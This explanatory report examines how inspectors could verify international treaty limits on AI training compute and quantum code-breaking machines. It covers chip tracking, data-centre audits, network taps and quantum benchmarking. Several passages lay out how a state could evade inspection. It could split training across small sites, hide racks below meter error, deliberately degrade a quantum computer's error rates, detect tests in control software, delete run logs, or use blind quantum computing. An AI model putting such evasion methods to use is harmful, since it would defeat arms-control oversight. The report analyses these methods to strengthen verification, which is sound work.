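Large AI data centres are now fairly easy to find. The research group Epoch AI publishes size estimates for many of the biggest, based on satellite images, building permits and company statements. Analysts can count the cooling units in an image, work out how much heat they remove, and so estimate how many chips the building can run. But companies announce most of these sites and don't try to hide them. Baker and colleagues class satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements to their main verification methods.

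A state could try to hide a large training run by dividing it among many buildings. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. Twenty such sites would hold 100,000 chips, and each would draw about 11 megawatts, so inspectors could easily mistake it for an ordinary commercial data centre. Moving data between buildings slows training, which is one reason companies prefer a few large sites when nothing forbids them. But a state breaking a ban would accept some delay in return for secrecy.

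Overhead monitoring would be useless for policing the strictest limits. Scher and colleagues' cap of 10²⁴ operations is what 290 H100 chips could perform in 100 days. Two racks of Blackwell chips could do the same work in the same time, and they would draw about 310 kilowatts, including cooling, which is less than many supermarkets and office blocks.

### Following AI chips

Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings. Few factories can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could count the chips there and then check that they stay where their owners have declared them. The simplest check is to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, which requires access but no new technology.

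The alternative is to have each chip prove its location. A trusted server sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs its reply with a private key, a secret number stored inside it. The server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within four milliseconds can be at most 400 kilometres away. The chip's owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem more distant, but cannot make the signal travel faster. Measurements from several servers narrow down the area, but may not identify the exact building.

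The method's main weakness is that a state could extract the key. A cheap device near the server could then answer in place of the real chip while that chip trains a forbidden model in another country. Scher and Thiergart conclude that chips probably need better protection against tampering before anyone can rely on this method. It also doesn't cover chips already sold without it, unless their owners fit a second processor to do the job.

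Customs records can be checked against a country's declarations. A sudden rise in chip imports, well beyond what the declared sites need, would suggest an undeclared site. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* cites a precedent, the US State Department's Blue Lantern programme, which checks the buyers of American defence exports before and after delivery. Governments can evade import monitoring by using older chips or making their own, as China already does to some extent.

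Even good records may not be accurate enough. Suppose that factories have produced 5 million H100s, an invented figure, and inspectors can account for 99 per cent of them. The missing 50,000 would be more than enough for a 100-day run of 10²⁶ operations, which needs 29,000. To rule out a run of 10²⁴ operations, inspectors would have to account for all but 290 chips, or 0.006 per cent of the total. Chips also fail and are scrapped, so a treaty would need proof of destruction as well as location.

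### Following quantum parts

Quantum computers have no equivalent of the AI chip, a single product that almost every large AI programme needs. The table compares the equipment that the four leading types of qubit require. It is adapted from *Quantum's Industrial Moment*, a study for the Center for a New American Security (Vidal Bustamante and Burke, 2026).

| Kind of qubit | Most revealing purchases | What the buyer may not need |
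|---|---|---|
| Superconducting circuits | Dilution refrigerators, helium-3, microwave electronics | Lasers to control the qubits |
| Trapped ions | Precise lasers, vacuum chambers, ion traps | Dilution refrigerators, helium-3 |
| Neutral atoms | Precise lasers, vacuum chambers, devices for steering light | Dilution refrigerators, helium-3 |
| Photons | Photonic chips, light detectors, helium-4 cooling | Helium-3 |

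Superconducting qubits are the easiest kind to trace. They work only within a few hundredths of a degree of absolute zero, so they need a dilution refrigerator, which cools by mixing helium-4, the common form of helium, with the very scarce helium-3. Only a handful of companies make these refrigerators, so an order for 90 would stand out.

Krelina points out that virtually all commercial helium-3 comes from the decay of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that states produce mainly for nuclear weapons. Monitoring helium-3 sales would therefore work worst against nuclear-armed states, which can use their own stocks. Some of these states are among the most likely to build a code-breaking machine. Modern refrigerators also recycle their helium, as Parker and Vermeer note, so a laboratory may place few repeat orders that could be tracked.

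Western sales records would miss much of a Chinese programme. Vidal Bustamante and Burke cite state-affiliated media reports from 2024 that the Chinese company QuantumCTek had begun mass-producing a dilution refrigerator. In 2025 China's industry ministry set firms the task of producing a refrigerator comparable to the leading Western models by 2026, along with control systems for computers with more than 1,000 qubits. Several countries now require export licences for cryogenic equipment, but these licences don't record domestic sales.

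Computers based on trapped ions or neutral atoms can operate without these refrigerators, because lasers cool the atoms directly while the surrounding equipment stays near room temperature. The atoms leave no useful record, since 100,000 of them weigh far less than a speck of dust. Investigators would have to trace the lasers, each tuned precisely to a transition in the atom. Even a small laser system with several colours can cost more than a million dollars, but remote sensing and laser weapons need similar components, so an order alone is weak evidence of a quantum computer. Lasers, too, are available from a Chinese supplier, PreciLasers of Shanghai, which sells products nearly identical to established Western ones at lower prices.

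In Cain and colleagues' estimates, described earlier, some of the smallest code-breaking designs use neutral atoms. A treaty agency that watched only refrigerators and helium-3 would miss them. The agency would also have to track lasers, vacuum equipment, photonic chips and control electronics, and accept many false alarms from universities and hospitals.

### Money and insiders

Payments may reveal a purchase that customs officers miss. Governments could require banks to report unusually large payments for AI hardware, then compare these reports with import records. In the early 2010s, a suspicious-activity report from one American bank led investigators to an international bribery scheme, and the authorities seized more than $100 million. But shell companies can disguise a buyer, and a government buying from its own factory does not need to use a bank that reports to anyone abroad. Quantum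 computers may also involve much smaller payments. A hundred thousand AI chips cost billions of dollars, while a quantum computer built to Hoefler and Troyer's target would cost less than many office buildings.

Insiders can reveal things that satellites cannot, such as what a site is for. Financial regulators have shown that rewards can encourage insiders to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. In a 2016 case, three people exposed the misuse of customer funds at the investment bank Merrill Lynch, which settled for $415 million. The whistleblowers received $83 million, or 20 per cent of the settlement.

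Treaty violations are a harder case, because the employer may be the state, which also runs the police. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes could start with relatively little preparation, but their success would depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. If each of 200 insiders had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87 per cent. With 20 insiders it would be 18 per cent. A government could therefore reduce the risk of exposure by keeping the team small, and fear of punishment might affect everyone on it at once. Regular private interviews with staff would give potential informants a safer way to talk, but the state would have to allow the interviews.

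### What remains unknown from outside

Finding a building does not show what it is used for. A data centre's power use gives a rough idea of how much computing it can do, but not of what kind of work it is doing. Scher and Thiergart think that if the operator wanted to deceive inspectors, they would have trouble distinguishing training from other work even by measuring individual chips' power, so readings taken at the fence would be of little use for this purpose.

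The main unknown about a quantum computer is whether it works. The Next Web's *PsiQuantum breaks ground in Australia* reported in June 2026 that the company had given no date for completing its full system, and that nobody had yet demonstrated a fault-tolerant quantum computer at commercial scale. Satellite images could show a cooling plant running for years while engineers struggled with error rates too high for the machine to break any code. If the engineers succeeded, the images might look the same. An inspector would have to test the machine inside the laboratory to learn its error rate.

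## Inspecting a quantum computing laboratory

An inspector can find out what a quantum computer can do by running many test programs, measuring the qubits, and working out the machine's error rates from the results. Looking inside the machine while it runs would not work, because observing qubits disturbs the information they hold. *Quantum Characterization, Verification, and Validation* (Blume-Kohout, Proctor and Young, 2025) reviews these tests. Physicists developed them to understand and improve their own machines, so the tests rely on the operator wanting an accurate answer, and an operator under treaty inspection may not want one.

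On a visit, the inspector would identify the kind of machine, count its working qubits and measure how often its operations fail. The inspector would then test error correction, and after that examine the control software and the records of past runs.

### Identifying the machine and counting its qubits

The kind of qubit determines what the inspector should count and which tests apply. An inspector can usually identify the kind from the refrigerators, lasers and other equipment. An inspection agency would need specialists in every kind. The 15 companies active in the Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, use about ten different designs. Joe Altepeter, who managed the programme when it began, said in TechTarget's *DARPA quantum computing benchmark test seeks 'utility scale'* that the designs require entirely different measurements, which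 is why many research centres work with only one or two designs.

The qubits in a neutral-atom machine are trapped atoms, which a camera can photograph. Superconducting qubits are fixed features of a chip, so an inspector can compare the chip with its design drawings. In a photonic machine the qubits are brief pulses of light, so the inspector would have to count the devices that produce and detect them. To find out which qubits work, the operator sets each one to 0 and reads it back, does the same with 1, and runs a two-qubit operation on every connected pair.

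An operator could understate the qubit count by loading fewer atoms than the machine can hold or disconnecting part of a chip, so inspectors should record the hardware's capacity as well as the number of qubits that respond. For example, laser power and optics limit how many atoms a machine can trap, and wiring limits how many qubits a superconducting machine can control.

An inspector may need only the qubit count to assess a small machine. *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Atom Computing, an American company, says it has built systems with more than 1,200 qubits. The smallest published designs for running Shor's algorithm on real encryption keys need about 10,000 qubits, so a 1,200-qubit machine could not break such a key, however low its error rate. Whether a much larger machine could do so depends on its error rate.

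### Measuring gate errors

Inspectors can't get a complete description of a large quantum computer's errors. The method that comes closest is tomography, which involves preparing the same quantum state many times, measuring it in different ways, and reconstructing it from the results. Describing the state of *n* qubits this way takes 4ⁿ numbers, and describing an operation on them takes about 16ⁿ, or roughly a million for five qubits. Blume-Kohout and colleagues put the practical limit at 8 to 10 qubits for states and 4 to 5 for operations.

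Randomised benchmarking gives much less information but costs far less. In its standard form, it produces a single average error rate for a set of gates, the basic operations on qubits. *Quantum Computer Benchmarking* (2025), a review of the field, describes the same basic procedure as Blume-Kohout and colleagues:

1. Choose many random sequences of gates, some short and some long.
2. Add a final gate to each sequence that would undo all the others if none of them had failed.
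3. Run each sequence many times and record how often the qubits return to their starting state.
4. Plot that fraction against the length of the sequence and fit a curve to it.

The curve has the form *F*(*m*) = *A* × *f*ᵐ + *B*, where *F*(*m*) is the fraction of successful returns after *m* gates. The number *f* measures how much of the signal survives each gate. For a single qubit, the average error rate is (1 − *f*)/2, so an *f* of 0.998 means an error rate of 0.1 per cent.

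If the machine prepares and reads its qubits perfectly, *A* and *B* are both one half. After 100 gates, a qubit then returns to its starting state 91 per cent of the time if the error rate is 0.1 per cent, but 77 per cent of the time if it is 0.3 per cent. With a thousand runs, an inspector could measure each figure to within about three percentage points and easily tell the two error rates apart.

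Fitting a curve, instead of testing one long sequence, separates gate errors from errors in preparing and reading the qubits. If the detector misreads 2 per cent of results, the curve starts at 98 per cent instead of 100, but *f* stays the same, so a poor detector does not make the gates look worse than they are.

The test also assumes that each error is independent of what happened before, but real machines drift as they warm up or as their control signals change. Qubits that perform well alone may disturb one another when they run together. Inspectors would therefore need to benchmark many qubits at once, and newer versions of the method can do this for tens or hundreds.

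Inspectors could also test the machine as a whole. IBM's quantum volume test runs random programs on *n* qubits with *n* layers of gates, and finds the largest *n* at which the success rate exceeds two thirds. If that is 20, the quantum volume is 2²⁰, or about a million. The test requires calculating the right answers on an ordinary computer, but Caltech notes that ordinary computers can't check quantum systems once they are large enough. A machine near a treaty limit would be well beyond that size. Researchers have adapted the test to avoid the full calculation, but this version still measures only how well the machine ran that day.

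### Testing error correction

A logical error test measures how well the physical qubits together preserve a stored value. The operator stores a known value, 0 or 1, in a logical qubit and runs many rounds of error correction, in which the machine checks for errors without reading the value. The operator then reads the value, and the inspector records how often it has changed. A full test repeats this with superpositions of 0 and 1, which are vulnerable to a second kind of error.

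The inspector then asks for the same test on a larger patch of the surface code. Below the threshold of about 1 per cent, logical errors fall exponentially as the patch grows, according to *Flow-Based Lattice Surgery Optimization with Runtime T Gate Scheduling* (2026). Fowler and Gidney (2018), in *Low overhead quantum computation using lattice surgery*, use this approximation for the logical error rate in each round:

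*p*_L ≈ 0.1 × (*p*/*p*_th)^((*d* + 1)/2)

Here *p* is the physical error rate, *p*_th is the threshold, and *d* is the side length of the patch. At a physical error rate of 0.1 per cent, each increase of two in *d* cuts logical errors tenfold, from 1 in 1,000 at *d* = 3 to 1 in 10,000 at *d* = 5. At 0.3 per cent, the same increase cuts them by a factor of only 3.3. In 2024 Google showed on a real machine that larger patches reduce logical errors, though each increase of two in *d* only about halved them.

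Code-breaking needs far lower error rates, which are hard to measure directly. At a rate of 10⁻¹⁴ per round, a logical qubit fails about once in 100 trillion rounds. Fowler and Gidney assume a round takes a millionth of a second, so an inspector watching one logical qubit would wait more than three years, on average, for a failure. Watching a thousand at once would shorten the wait to about 28 hours. If the machine has too few logical qubits for this, the inspector has to extrapolate from small patches of qubits, and the result may be too optimistic if rare events, such as bursts of radiation, disturb many qubits together.

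A machine can also store logical qubits well without being able to compute with them. Some operations are easy in the surface code, but the Toffoli gates needed for factoring use up specially prepared qubits called magic states. Fowler and Gidney describe a process that turns 15 imperfect magic states into one better one. If each input has an error probability of *p*, the output has an error probability of about 35*p*³, so 1 in 1,000 becomes about 3.5 in 100 million.

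In the lowest estimate, breaking elliptic-curve encryption takes about 58 million Toffoli gates. Even if each gate needed only one magic state, about two of the states would be faulty after one round of distillation, so the machine would need a second round or a better method. An inspector should therefore ask the operator to produce magic states and show how often they are faulty. A machine that makes them quickly and accurately is much closer to breaking codes than one that can only store data.

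### Why a poor result proves little

A good result in any of these tests shows that the machine can reach that level. If it factors a large number that the inspectors brought, they can confirm the result by multiplying the factors. A poor result may mean either that the machine is poor or that the operator ran it badly.

An operator can easily make a quantum computer perform badly by mistuning a laser, warming a refrigerator slightly, adding electrical noise, or installing error-correction software that often misjudges where the errors are. *Randomized Benchmarking of Clifford Operators* (2018) points out that benchmarking results depend on how steady the gates remain during long sequences, when nobody can keep recalibrating them. An operator could neglect calibration before the visit and blame the poor result on drift.

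Small changes in the physical error rate have a large effect on the apparent number of logical qubits. Suppose a treaty allows at most 1,000 logical qubits with an error rate of 10⁻¹⁴ per round, and a laboratory has 2 million working physical qubits. At a true error rate of 0.1 per cent, *p*/*p*_th is 0.1. The formula then requires (*d* + 1)/2 to be 13, so *d* is 25 and each logical qubit needs 1,249 physical qubits. If the operator makes the error rate look like 0.3 per cent, the formula gives a *d* of 49 and 4,801 physical qubits per logical qubit.

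| Error rate the inspector measures | Patch side needed | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Logical qubits from 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25 | 1,249 | 1,601 |
| 0.2% | 37 | 2,737 | 730 |
| 0.3% | 49 | 4,801 | 416 |
| 0.5% | 87 | 15,137 | 132 |
| 1% or more | none is large enough | – | 0 |

The machine exceeds the limit by 60 per cent, but at an apparent error rate of 0.3 per cent it seems to have less than half the permitted capacity. Its apparent capacity falls almost fourfold when only 2 more operations in every 1,000 fail. Fowler and Gidney allow about 3*d*² physical qubits per logical qubit, to leave working space between the patches. Using their figure would reduce all the totals by a third, to about 1,067 at 0.1 per cent and 278 at 0.3 per cent, and the inspector would still reach the wrong conclusion.

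Inspectors have some ways to detect an operator who deliberately makes a quantum computer perform worse than it can. Blume-Kohout and colleagues describe tests that separate random errors from consistent ones, such as a control pulse that always turns a qubit slightly too far. An operator can often correct consistent errors by recalibrating, so an inspector who found many of them would know that the hardware could do better. A careful operator trying to avoid detection would add random noise instead.

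The control software could also detect when a test was under way and add errors until it ended. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they ran. A standard benchmarking sequence is easy to detect because it ends by undoing all the operations before it. Inspectors could use tests without this pattern or run the machine with their own software.

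Even a test done honestly shows only what a machine can do with the methods in use at the time. Fowler and Gidney found a way to run one program on 370,000 physical qubits instead of 1.8 million, with the same error rate and a similar running time. An inspector who tested a 400,000-qubit machine using the older method would have judged it far too small for that program.

Blume-Kohout and colleagues note that certifying a quantum device usually means measuring its quality and checking that the result is above a threshold. A treaty inspector has to establish that the machine would stay below a threshold whatever its operator did, which no performance test can show. The inspector could instead ignore the measured error rate and assume the best rate anyone has reported for that kind of qubit, so that the operator would gain nothing by running the machine badly. But this would effectively turn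 a limit on logical qubits back into one on physical qubits, and an honest laboratory with a large but unreliable machine could be in breach.

### Control software and run logs

Records made before the visit are harder to manipulate than a test during it, provided the operator did not expect anyone to read them. Laboratories calibrate their machines regularly and keep the results. If the logged error rate was 0.1 per cent for months and 0.3 per cent in the week the inspectors arrived, the operator has to explain the increase. Design documents can also help, because engineers who ordered parts for a machine with a 0.1 per cent error rate presumably expected to achieve that rate.

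Logs are also the main evidence of what the machine has computed. The qubits hold no trace of a run once the operator resets them, but the control system is an ordinary computer that translates a program into a long list of timed pulses. In Shor's algorithm, the number to be factored determines many of the values in that list, so an inspector with the complete list could in principle recover the number and check whether it was part of someone's encryption key.

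An operator could delete the instructions or replace them with those of a chemistry program. Inspectors would then have to compare the logs with the cooling and electricity records to look for gaps. If those records show that a machine ran for 30 days but the logs cover only 24, the missing six days are enough for two runs of the factoring design that Sharma and Lau estimated would take 2.66 days. The gap would not prove a violation, because laboratories also spend days on repairs and calibration.

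Keeping all the data from a quantum computer would be expensive. A superconducting machine with a million qubits would measure about half of them every microsecond to look for errors, producing 62.5 gigabytes of data a second, or 5.4 petabytes a day. These readings show where errors occurred but not the values in the logical qubits, so operators have a good reason to discard them. A treaty should specify which records laboratories must keep, probably the compiled programs, calibration results and running times.

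### Blind quantum computing

Even complete and accurate logs may not reveal what a machine computed, because a customer can hide the task from the machine's owner. In 2009, Anne Broadbent, Joseph Fitzsimons and Elham Kashefi published the best-known method for this, called blind quantum computing.

The customer prepares single qubits, each set to a secret angle chosen at random from eight, and sends them to the quantum computer. The computer links them into a grid that is the same for every task of a given size. The customer then tells the computer the angle at which to measure each qubit, and the sequence of measurements carries out the computation.

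The customer hides the angle that the computation needs by adding the qubit's secret angle to it and, at random, either another 180 degrees or nothing. If the computation needs 45 degrees, the secret angle is 90, and the customer adds the extra 180, the customer tells the owner to measure at 315 degrees. The owner would receive the same instruction if the computation needed 0 degrees, the secret angle was 135, and the customer added 180. Every instruction is equally likely whatever the task, so the owner learns only the maximum size of the computation. The customer knows the random choices and can correct the results.

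An inspector who seized the owner's logs would find only random-looking angles. A state could therefore rent a lawful machine abroad and use it to factor another government's key. The owner could truthfully deny knowing about it. The size of the job might raise suspicion, but a large chemistry simulation could look the same.

Researchers have demonstrated the method only in small experiments, and it needs a link that can carry qubits from the customer to the computer. An inspector could look for that link, but its absence would not rule out computation on encrypted data. Cryptographers have since found ways for a customer with only an ordinary computer to have a quantum machine do such work, though they require much more computation.

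Blind computing does not hide the hardware, so it undermines a ban on code-breaking much more than it undermines a limit on qubits. A treaty could also require owners to refuse very large blind jobs or to record who ordered them. Drug companies and other customers with valuable secrets would probably object.

Inspectors might be able to use the same technique by submitting test programs blindly through an ordinary customer account. The owner could not tell the tests from paid work and would have to spoil real customers' results to fail the tests. This would work only on machines that serve outside customers, which would exclude a secret military computer.

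### Checking a quantum computer with an ordinary one

Many quantum computations, unlike factoring, give answers that are hard to check. If a laboratory says its machine spent three weeks simulating a molecule, an inspector with an ordinary computer may be unable to tell whether the result is right.

In 2018 Urmila Mahadev showed that an ordinary computer can check any computation that a quantum computer can do efficiently. Earlier methods required the checker to have a small quantum device or to query two quantum computers that couldn't communicate with each other.

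Her method commits the quantum computer to a quantum state before the checker reveals which test it will run. The checker sends the computer a mathematical function in which every output comes from exactly two inputs. Finding both inputs is extremely hard without a secret key, which the checker keeps. The quantum computer applies the function to a combination of many inputs and reports the output. This leaves it with a combination of the two matching inputs, tied to the qubit that the checker wants to test.

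The checker now randomly asks the machine for one of two things. The machine must either return one of the two inputs, which the checker can easily verify, or report a measurement that only someone with the key can translate into a property of the original qubit. A machine that did not hold a quantum state could not reliably satisfy both requests. The checker can confirm the final answer by repeating this process on qubits that encode the whole computation.

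Mahadev proved that a dishonest machine is very unlikely to get the checker to accept a wrong answer, provided that quantum computers cannot efficiently solve learning with errors, the problem of recovering secret numbers from equations containing small random mistakes. The method needs many more qubits and operations than the computation it checks, and experimenters have run only much simpler related protocols.

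For an inspector, the method's main limitation is that it verifies only one answer. A laboratory could prove that its molecular simulation was correct without revealing that the simulation took two days and that the machine spent another 19 days factoring keys. The laboratory could also pass the questions to a different quantum computer elsewhere. The method also cannot show that a machine is unable to do something, since an operator can always fail on purpose. In a treaty, it would be most useful for supporting a specific claim about a logged computation, and zero-knowledge proofs about quantum circuits might let the operator support that claim without disclosing the program.

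### DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative

The nearest existing model for expert inspection is the DARPA programme mentioned above, which began in 2024. It aims to find out whether anyone can build, by 2033, a quantum computer whose computing value exceeds its cost. IBM (2026), a participant, describes a process in which independent experts extensively test and measure a company's hardware, engineering and overall design.

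| Stage | Expected length | Maximum funding per company | What the evaluators examine | Active companies, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 months | $1 million | Whether the concept is plausible | 2 |
| B | 12 months | $15 million | The development plan, its risks and the prototypes needed | 7 |
| C | About 36 months | $300 million | Components, prototypes and whether the full machine would work | 6 |

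In Stage A, the company writes a report on its design, and the government team reviews it in person in the fourth month. *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI)* (Altepeter, 2024) showed companies a scheme with 50 criteria, covering areas such as noise, software, the supply chain and how well components work together. Evaluators rate each criterion on a five-point scale from "does not meet" to "greatly exceeds". A treaty agency could adapt such a checklist, because it would make inspectors examine every part of the machine, including parts the host preferred not to discuss.

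The programme needs a large staff. The Georgia Tech Research Institute's 40-person team works with 13 other research organisations and more than 400 other outside experts (GTRI, 2026). That is roughly 30 evaluators for each company now active. Craig Clark, who leads the Georgia Tech team, thinks more of the evaluators specialise in other fields than in quantum computing, since the questions also cover power supplies, cooling and building design.

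DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026) sets out strict terms under which new entrants share valuable information. The most sensitive data stay within DARPA and the evaluation team unless the company agrees in writing to their release, and the government may not use them for manufacturing. Outside contractors on the team must not disclose the information publicly or be affiliated with a participating company or its direct competitors. A second category of data can be shared somewhat more widely within the US government.

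DARPA has assessed more than 20 companies since the programme began. Microsoft and PsiQuantum reached Stage C first, and Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ joined them in October 2026. The six companies are pursuing six different kinds of qubit. Entry to Stage C means that DARPA considers a plan worth testing, not that the machine works. But DARPA has become much more optimistic since 2024, when Altepeter called success by 2033 unlikely in a presentation. It now thinks it more likely than not that at least one company will succeed.

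These companies volunteered, and each has a strong reason to show evaluators its best work, because success brings funding, a respected endorsement and possibly a government customer. The three stages last about four and a half years in total, so evaluators have time to watch prototypes improve. A treaty inspector might have only a few days, and the laboratory's staff would benefit from appearing less capable than they are.

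The burden of proof would also have to change. When DARPA (2024) announced the programme, Altepeter said, "Our opening position is skepticism," meaning that the agency would assume a design would fail until the company proved otherwise. This assumption protects DARPA against exaggeration, but an inspector who made it would accept a failed test as evidence of compliance. Inspectors would therefore have to start by assuming that the machine works better than its operator admits.

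## Inspecting an AI data centre

Manufacturers publish the top speed of each AI chip, so data-centre inspectors can skip the long performance tests that a quantum computer needs. They have to count the chips at the site, which takes time and simple tools. They also have to find out what the operator has used the chips for, and engineers are still testing the instruments for that.

Suppose a state has declared a site with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. At 72 chips to a rack, the site has 1,389 racks, and it draws about 216 megawatts including cooling.

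### Checking the building plan

The operator would hand over floor plans and wiring diagrams, and the inspectors would walk through the building with laser distance meters. If the outer walls enclose 12,000 square metres and the rooms add up to only 11,000, the inspectors would ask to see the rest. The IAEA makes a similar comparison, called design information verification, at nuclear plants.

Inspectors can also compare the power entering the building with the power that reaches the declared rooms. A hidden hall of 5,000 chips would take about 11 megawatts, or 5 per cent of the total, which ordinary meters would show. Two hidden racks would take about 310 kilowatts, or 0.14 per cent. Commercial meters are typically accurate only to between 0.2 and 0.5 per cent, so the racks' power draw would fall within the measurement error. Yet in 100 days, two racks could reach the cap of 10²⁴ operations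 that Scher and colleagues proposed. To enforce a cap that low, inspectors would have to follow the power cables and cooling pipes by eye.

Inspectors would also trace every fibre-optic cable that leaves the building, because a cable could connect the declared chips to undeclared ones elsewhere. Monitoring devices installed later can record traffic only on cables that the inspectors know about.

### Matching chips to the inventory

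The declaration would give each chip's serial number, rack and position. In a Blackwell rack, the chips sit on trays under liquid-cooled plates, so an inspector has to shut down a tray and pull it out to see them. Software can read the serial numbers much faster, but the operator controls the software. A reasonable compromise is to count every rack and tray, then open a random sample.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says states could begin inspecting AI data centres almost immediately. MIRI's *Summary* of its research describes inspectors counting the chips, checking them for tampering, auditing the site's security and installing cameras, perhaps under an arrangement like the START nuclear arms treaties. The count matters because a chip missing from a declared site may be in use at an undeclared one.

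Inspectors looking for tampering would compare the opened trays with a reference tray. They could spot a swapped chip, an extra network port or a small radio transmitter, but they could not rely on finding changes inside the silicon. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper by MIRI researcher Naci Cankaya, describes an extreme case in which researchers sabotaged a chip design by altering only the traces of other elements that give silicon its electrical properties. They added no parts and left the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the sabotage.

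### How many chips to check

If an operator has altered a fraction *f* of the chips, the probability that *n* randomly chosen chips are all unaltered is about (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one altered chip among them is therefore about 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

| Altered chips out of 100,000 | Chance of finding one in 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | 95% | 299 |
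| 144 (two racks' worth) | 35% | 2,079 |
| 100 (0.1%) | 26% | 2,995 |

The last column is the solution of (1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *n*, which is ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *f*). For small fractions this is close to 3 ÷ *f*, so a violation one-tenth the size needs a sample about ten times as large. The formula applies when inspectors might pick the same chip twice. If they never do, the 0.1 per cent case needs 2,950 checks instead of 2,995.

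The size of the site hardly affects these numbers. Three hundred checks have the same 95 per cent chance of exposing a 1 per cent violation among a million chips, but 1 per cent of a million is 10,000 chips. Negotiators should therefore decide how many altered chips would be dangerous, then calculate what fraction of each site's chips that number represents.

If each check takes 20 minutes (an invented figure), ten inspectors working eight-hour days would finish 300 checks in a little over a day and 2,995 in twelve and a half days. If the inspectors recognised an altered chip only half the time, they would need about 5,990 checks instead of 2,995.

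Inspectors could save time by checking whole racks, but they would be much less likely to find altered chips that sat together. If an operator had altered every chip in two racks, a check of 3,000 chips chosen from all over the site would include at least one altered chip about 99 per cent of the time. The same effort spent on 42 complete racks would find an altered rack only 6 per cent of the time. Checking one chip in every rack would take 1,389 checks and would be certain to find an altered chip.

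Even a 26 per cent chance of detection may deter a state that badly wants to avoid exposure. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography that cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. At 26 per cent, the loss has to be about four times the gain. If the inspectors make ten visits, each with a fresh random sample of 300, and the altered chips are still there, the chance of finding at least one rises to 95 per cent.

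### Seals and cameras

A count of chips is accurate only until somebody moves one, so inspectors would seal the racks before leaving. Seals show that someone has opened a rack but don't prevent it. One type that nuclear inspectors use has a loop of optical fibre whose ends show a unique pattern of light, which is very hard to reproduce once the loop has been cut.

Repairs would complicate the use of seals. If 5 per cent of the chips failed each year (another invented figure), technicians would replace about 14 a day, breaking a seal each time. The treaty would need a routine for repairs, such as recording each replacement on camera, locking away the failed chips and fitting new seals at the next visit. Without one, inspectors would return to hundreds of broken seals and could not tell which were suspicious.

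Cankaya doubts that seals and cameras alone would stop a highly capable state, and thinks full protection against tampering may never be possible. His design therefore adds continuous monitoring of the outer perimeter, of everyone who enters and the equipment they touch, and of the cables to the monitoring devices. Other sensors listen for radio or sound signals that could carry data out of the building, and send inspectors only an alarm. Inspectors occasionally check the seals and sensors at random. The design may also need guards from varied backgrounds, so that no single government can easily recruit the whole team.

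### Telling training from inference

Even with every chip counted and sealed, the inspectors would not know whether the operator was training a new model or running inference (using a finished model to answer requests). Instruments can measure physical differences between the two. During training, each chip calculates how the model's weights should change to fit its share of the examples. The chips then combine these corrections, called gradients, before they all start the next step. Thousands of chips exchange enormous amounts of data, and their power use tends to rise and fall together. Chips running inference work in smaller groups and mostly send out text.

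Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference. The model writes many answers and a grading program scores them before the weights change, so the chips spend much of the run doing what looks like inference.

The inspectors' task also depends on the wording of the rule. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would be lawful with approval and monitoring, so inspectors would have to detect a run and measure its size. A rule that allows only inference from approved models would be simpler to check. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) notes growing interest in starting with such a rule, but warns against putting most of the field's technical and political effort into it. Methods for verifying training are probably harder to build, but they would allow some training to continue.

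### Network taps

A network tap copies the data passing along a cable without interrupting it. On optical fibre, a tap can be a simple glass splitter that diverts part of the light. Cankaya studied taps in detail in a research note, and the procedure set out by Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, has four steps:

1. The operator declares what the chips are doing, including the models, code and data.
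2. The tap turns each block of traffic into a hash, a short string of digits that changes completely if anyone alters the block, and from which nobody can work out the contents.
3. The inspectors store the hashes, while the operator keeps the original data.
4. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce data that match both the hashes and the declaration.

The operator cannot later invent a different history, because the invented data would give different hashes. The inspectors learn little until they challenge a hash, and even then a secure computer on site can examine the data for them.

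Engineers still have to decide what to hash. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* lists several options, from the entire data packet to only the message inside it. Operators rarely keep the headers, which are the addresses and counters around the message. If the tap hashes the headers too, an honest operator may be unable to reproduce the hash months later. Cankaya estimates that keeping them would roughly triple the storage needed.

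Taps are cheapest at the edge of the building, where relatively little data passes. Cankaya calculates that 256 of Nvidia's H100 chips serving a chatbot produce about 385,000 words or word fragments a second. At 250 bytes each, mostly packaging, this comes to 0.77 gigabits a second, so 200,000 chips would produce about 600. To be safe, he priced equipment for 100 times as much traffic:

- 150 programmable processors at $5,000 each cost $750,000.
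- 300 optical transceivers at $450 each cost $135,000.

The total of $885,000 is about 0.01 per cent of the $9.3 billion that xAI's Colossus 1 data centre cost, according to an Epoch AI estimate. Financial firms already use similar equipment. The German stock exchange, for example, has dozens of devices that record trading traffic with precise timestamps.

Taps inside the building reveal more but cost more. Taps on the links to storage would show which models and training data the chips load and when the chips save a new version of the weights. Cankaya estimates that these taps would cost 0.3 to 0.5 per cent as much as the data centre. The links between groups of chips, which carry gradients, have so much traffic that taps there could record only random samples, at an estimated 0.2 to 1.5 per cent of the data centre's cost.

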